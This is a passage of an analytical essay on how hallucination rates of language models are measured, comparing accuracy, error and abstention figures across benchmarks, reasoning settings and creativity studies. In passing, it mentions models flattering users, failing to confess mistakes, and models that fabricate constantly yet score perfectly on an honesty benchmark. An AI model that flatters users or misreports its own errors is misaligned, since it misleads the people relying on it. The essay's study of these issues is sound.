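The invented answers are harder to classify. If a model gives a different birthday on every attempt, as DeepSeek-V3 did, Ren and colleagues' method would record no consistent belief about the date, so an invented date could not count as a lie. A model could therefore hallucinate constantly and still get a perfect honesty score on MASK.

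According to OpenAI, when its model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Dietz and colleagues found that their honest persona could review most kinds of misbehaviour it had not trained on, but did very badly on fabricated statistics unless its training included them. They suggest that a model may never represent a statistic it invents as false, whereas a model flattering a user has some record of acting against the user's interests.

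If that is right, training a model to report what it believes will do little to reduce its hallucinations unless the model can also tell a recalled fact from an invented one. The known-answer features in Claude, which depend partly on how familiar a name is, are only a partial signal of that difference.

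## What error rates in deployed models show

On some tests, the leading models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than those of a year earlier. This could be because they know more, abstain more often, or have a factual mode. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how the newer models handle the questions that earlier ones got wrong, and whether the newer models' weights can still produce the old behavior.

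### Three ways to count errors

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of all replies | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 40% | 100% |

A and B have the same accuracy, although A makes 30 more mistakes. C gets more answers right than A and makes ten fewer mistakes, but the two have the same figure in the last row. The share of all replies that are wrong ranks the three models sensibly, but a model that always abstained would beat them all with 0%. No single row is enough, but accuracy and either of the other two rows together determine the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

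People use "hallucination rate" for more than one of these measures. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses it for the last one, which readers often misunderstand. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as a share of all answers, but it also reports that a model got 54% of the questions right and hallucinated on 88%. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%.

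These numbers change differently depending on why the error rate fell. If a model learns more facts but still guesses about the rest, right answers rise and the last row stays near 100%. If it becomes more cautious, abstentions replace wrong answers and usually some right ones too. A factual mode, while switched on, could produce the same numbers as well-judged caution, and only the switching and transfer tests would distinguish the two.

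### Closed-book tests

A closed-book test gives the model no documents or search engine, so it has to answer from stored knowledge. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. GPT-4o and Claude both got fewer than half right. Some of the reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) filtered and modified the original questions to produce a cleaner set of 1,000.

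FACTS Parametric is the closed-book part of the FACTS benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues chose questions on subjects that interest many users, and required Wikipedia to support every answer, because models have probably seen Wikipedia in training. Each fact is either permanent or tied to a date in the question, so the test doesn't penalise a model for having old information.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of these tests here because its published scores reveal abstentions as well as errors. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so memorisation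 of the public questions doesn't seem to explain the scores.

These tests don't measure how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user. The questions in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric were selected to be hard for models, and most chatbots can now search the web. With search, Google's AI Overviews answered 91% of SimpleQA questions correctly in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

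### Right, wrong and neither

Artificial Analysis publishes an accuracy, a hallucination rate and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of them give the full breakdown. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If r is the percentage it got right, then

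r − 0.11 × (100 − r) = 54

so r is about 59. About 5% of its answers were wrong, and on the other 37% it abstained or gave a partial answer (the three add up to 101 because of rounding).

The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. The first six rows use the original questions and the last four use version 1.1, so scores from the two groups aren't directly comparable. Some entries are ranges because Artificial Analysis' summaries list only the top three models on each measure, and a model outside the top three can't have scored better than the third-place model. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page of September 2026, and the version 1.1 figures are from early November.

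| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | about 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | about 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 50–65% | 6–21% | 14–43% | 13–60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
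| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 54–66% | 6–18% | 16–39% | 14–53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% or less | 2–4% | 50% or more | 4% |

The words in brackets are reasoning settings. The Claude entries also allow a fallback to another model, so their results may come from more than one set of weights.

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but makes more than four times as many mistakes. Which model is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable leads by nine points. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, as in the net score, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. With a penalty of 9, which would suit a user who wanted an answer only when the model's confidence was at least 90%, Carbon's total stays above zero and Fable's falls to about −130.

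Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) concludes from Carbon's score of 54 that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. But a net score of 54 can result from very different kinds of behaviour. When Carbon gave an answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable. The questions it didn't answer are the main reason its score isn't higher. The headline also describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon, which Google announced a month earlier, has a lower hallucination rate.

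A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still answer few questions correctly. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it has only about one billion weights and presumably declined to answer almost every question. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model intelligence. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns up to 10 points out of 100 for accuracy and up to 5 for avoiding hallucinations. A model that always abstained would therefore earn 5 points on these two measures, one more than a model that answered every question and got 40% right.

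### More knowledge, then more abstention

Google DeepMind (2025) tested its own models and reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. But the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience stayed at 88% between the two models, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

A model can make fewer mistakes while its hallucination rate stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked below GPT-5 in accuracy, so it got at most 39% of questions right and at least 53% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got about 53% right and 41% wrong when it came out. The newer model gave at least twelve fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, even though it was just as likely to guess when it didn't know. Learning more facts would produce this drop, so the drop is not evidence of a factual mode.

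The second improvement, by contrast, came from abstaining more often. Artificial Analysis' figures of March 2026 imply that from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, right answers fell by one percentage point and wrong ones by about 18. If the newer model had abstained equally often but at random, right answers would have fallen from 56% to about 45%, and wrong ones only from 40% to 32%. The abstentions were therefore highly selective, as they were after the reinforcement learning that rewarded small models for saying "I don't know".

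Google may have used similar training, but the scores can't confirm that. They also can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro can still guess as the older model did. The two models have different weights, so the threshold for answering may have changed permanently, which is the simpler explanation. To find a mode, a tester would have to get 3.1 Pro to guess again without retraining it, then check that the extra answers were mostly wrong.

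Knowledge and caution also vary separately between companies' models. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Claude's strong net scores to a low hallucination rate, and those of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to accuracy. It suggested that Grok 4 may have recalled so many facts because of its size, which Elon Musk put at three trillion weights. A larger model can store more facts, but there is no obvious reason why size alone would make it abstain when it lacks an answer.

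### Subjects within a model

In Jackson and colleagues' original results, the top models across the six fields came from three different companies. This shows that a model's reliability depends on the subject, but it doesn't explain why. A model might be worse at law because it has learned less law, or because it guesses more freely on legal questions.

The two explanations predict different error rates. Suppose a model gets 70% of health questions right and 10% wrong, and abstains on the other 20%. Wrong answers then make up a third of its misses, counting abstentions as misses. If it gets only 40% of law questions right but is equally cautious, it should get about 20% wrong and abstain on about 40%. If it instead gets 50% wrong and abstains on 10%, wrong answers make up five-sixths of its misses, and its caution has not carried over from health to law. Only the second result would count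 against a general factual mode.

Artificial Analysis publishes coloured charts for each field, scaled separately so that green marks the best model in that field. A model can be green in law and yellow in health while knowing more about health, so the colours don't show which fields a model knows best.

A rougher comparison is possible for GPT-5, which took two closed-book tests with different kinds of question. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on FACTS Parametric it got 55.7% right and declined 13%, which leaves about 31% wrong. On the professional questions of AA-Omniscience it got 39% right and 49% wrong, and gave no full answer to 12%. It got far fewer of the professional questions right but abstained about as often, so wrong answers made up for almost all of the drop in correct ones. If its abstentions had depended closely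 on what it knew, they should have risen too. The two tests use different instructions and graders, and may have used different reasoning settings, so the comparison is imprecise. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the FACTS questions, so a model can abstain much more often on that test than GPT-5 did.

### Reasoning on and off

Many chatbots let users choose whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and for how long. This is the closest setting they offer to a factual mode. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, users can reverse it, and the extra text can help the model recall related facts and notice contradictions. Longer reasoning could also cause errors, because it contains more claims that might be false and may lead the model to give an answer it would otherwise have withheld.

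The worry that reasoning increases hallucination became widespread in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. The system card, a report on tests published with the release, gave results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. All three models in the table reason before they answer. The last column is based on the assumption that the models abstained on every question not counted as right or as a hallucination.

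| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (the older model) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

From o1 to o3, the hallucination rate doubled, but the share of right answers also rose by 12 points. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. The figures fit that explanation, and a lower threshold for answering would produce them. o3 answered 29 more questions in every hundred than o1 did, and if it treated the others as before, about 12 of the extra answers were right and 17 were wrong. o4-mini, by contrast, was less accurate than o1 as well as wrong more often. It is a smaller model, and it seems to have stored fewer facts without abstaining enough to make up for it.

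The rise in errors was reversible. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025, on SimpleQA. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Its error rate was 49 points lower, while its share of correct answers was only two points lower. Both models reason, so reasoning itself can't have made o4-mini guess. A more likely cause is what the developer rewarded in training.

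These comparisons are all between models with different weights. Claude 4.5 Haiku provides some evidence about a single model with reasoning on and off. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it with reasoning off as having one of the three lowest hallucination rates, 25%. The same model with reasoning on was not in the top three, so if Artificial Analysis tested both settings, reasoning didn't lower the hallucination rate, though it may have raised accuracy.

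Some models were also tested with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the version 1.1 questions right at the "max" setting and 67% at the next setting down. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 on the original questions at "high" and 43 at "xhigh", which allows more reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 had a better net score at "max" than at "xhigh" without being more accurate, so it must have given fewer wrong answers, though perhaps by only one or two points. None of these differences means much, because Artificial Analysis asks each question only once, and chance alone can move an accuracy score on 3,000 questions by nearly two points either way.

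Extra reasoning does little here, which makes sense because no model can work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. Reasoning could still help a model notice that it doesn't know a fact, which a factual mode would require. At the top settings, where the model has already reasoned at length, any such effect is too small to see.

Temperature can also distort comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning scores on these leaderboards. Artificial Analysis normally uses a temperature of 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for models with it. A model that only slightly favours answering over abstaining always answers at 0 but often abstains at 0.6, even if the reasoning changed nothing. A fair test would hold the temperature fixed and report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions with and without reasoning.

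So far, the data show large, selective changes between successive models, as new knowledge and new thresholds would produce. Users can change the reasoning setting, but this has a small effect by comparison. A factual mode would instead produce large differences between two settings of the same model.

### Whether fewer errors mean less creativity

Another way to look for a factual mode is to examine a model's creative work. If factual control came from a general restriction on what the model writes, it should make stories and ideas less varied too, whereas a mode that a user can turn off would not reduce variety once it was off.

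*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) tested three methods of reducing hallucination: Chain of Verification, DoLa and retrieval. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions that check it, and then revises the draft. DoLa gives more weight to tokens whose probability rises in the later layers. The experiments measured two parts of creativity before and after applying each method: convergent thinking, which is finding a solution that works within given limits, and divergent thinking, which is coming up with many different ideas.

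Chain of Verification increased divergent thinking, DoLa reduced it and retrieval made little difference. None of the three noticeably reduced convergent thinking. The researchers had expected all three methods to suppress creativity, because an unusual association can look much like a hallucination, but the results suggest that reducing errors doesn't always mean fewer ideas. Chain of Verification may help because its checking questions give the model more material to work with, while DoLa changes how every token is chosen, including tokens that aren't part of a factual claim.

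A programming solution or a plot twist isn't an assertion about the world, so a factual mode as defined here would have no reason to restrict it. A method that makes such work less varied is therefore acting on text in general. DoLa's drawback is easy to avoid, because turning it off restores the original model exactly. That doesn't help a user who needs facts and new ideas in the same answer, such as a scientist looking for a hypothesis.

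Changes to the weights are harder to undo. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) altered a model's weights to make its ideas more varied. It used the Divergent Association Task, in which the model lists words that are as unrelated to each other as possible, so "cat, justice, volcano" scores higher than "cat, dog, horse". The method worked better than prompting, steering activations or changing how tokens are sampled. But *CreativityNeuro* found evidence that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are not separable in the weights, so a developer who adjusts one may well disturb the other.

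This is compatible with a factual mode, because the same weights can produce very different activations for a story and for a factual question. But it suggests that developers can't simply put facts in one set of weights and imagination in another. If they retrain a model to guess less, they should retest its fiction, including stories that require false facts, such as a parliament in the wrong city.
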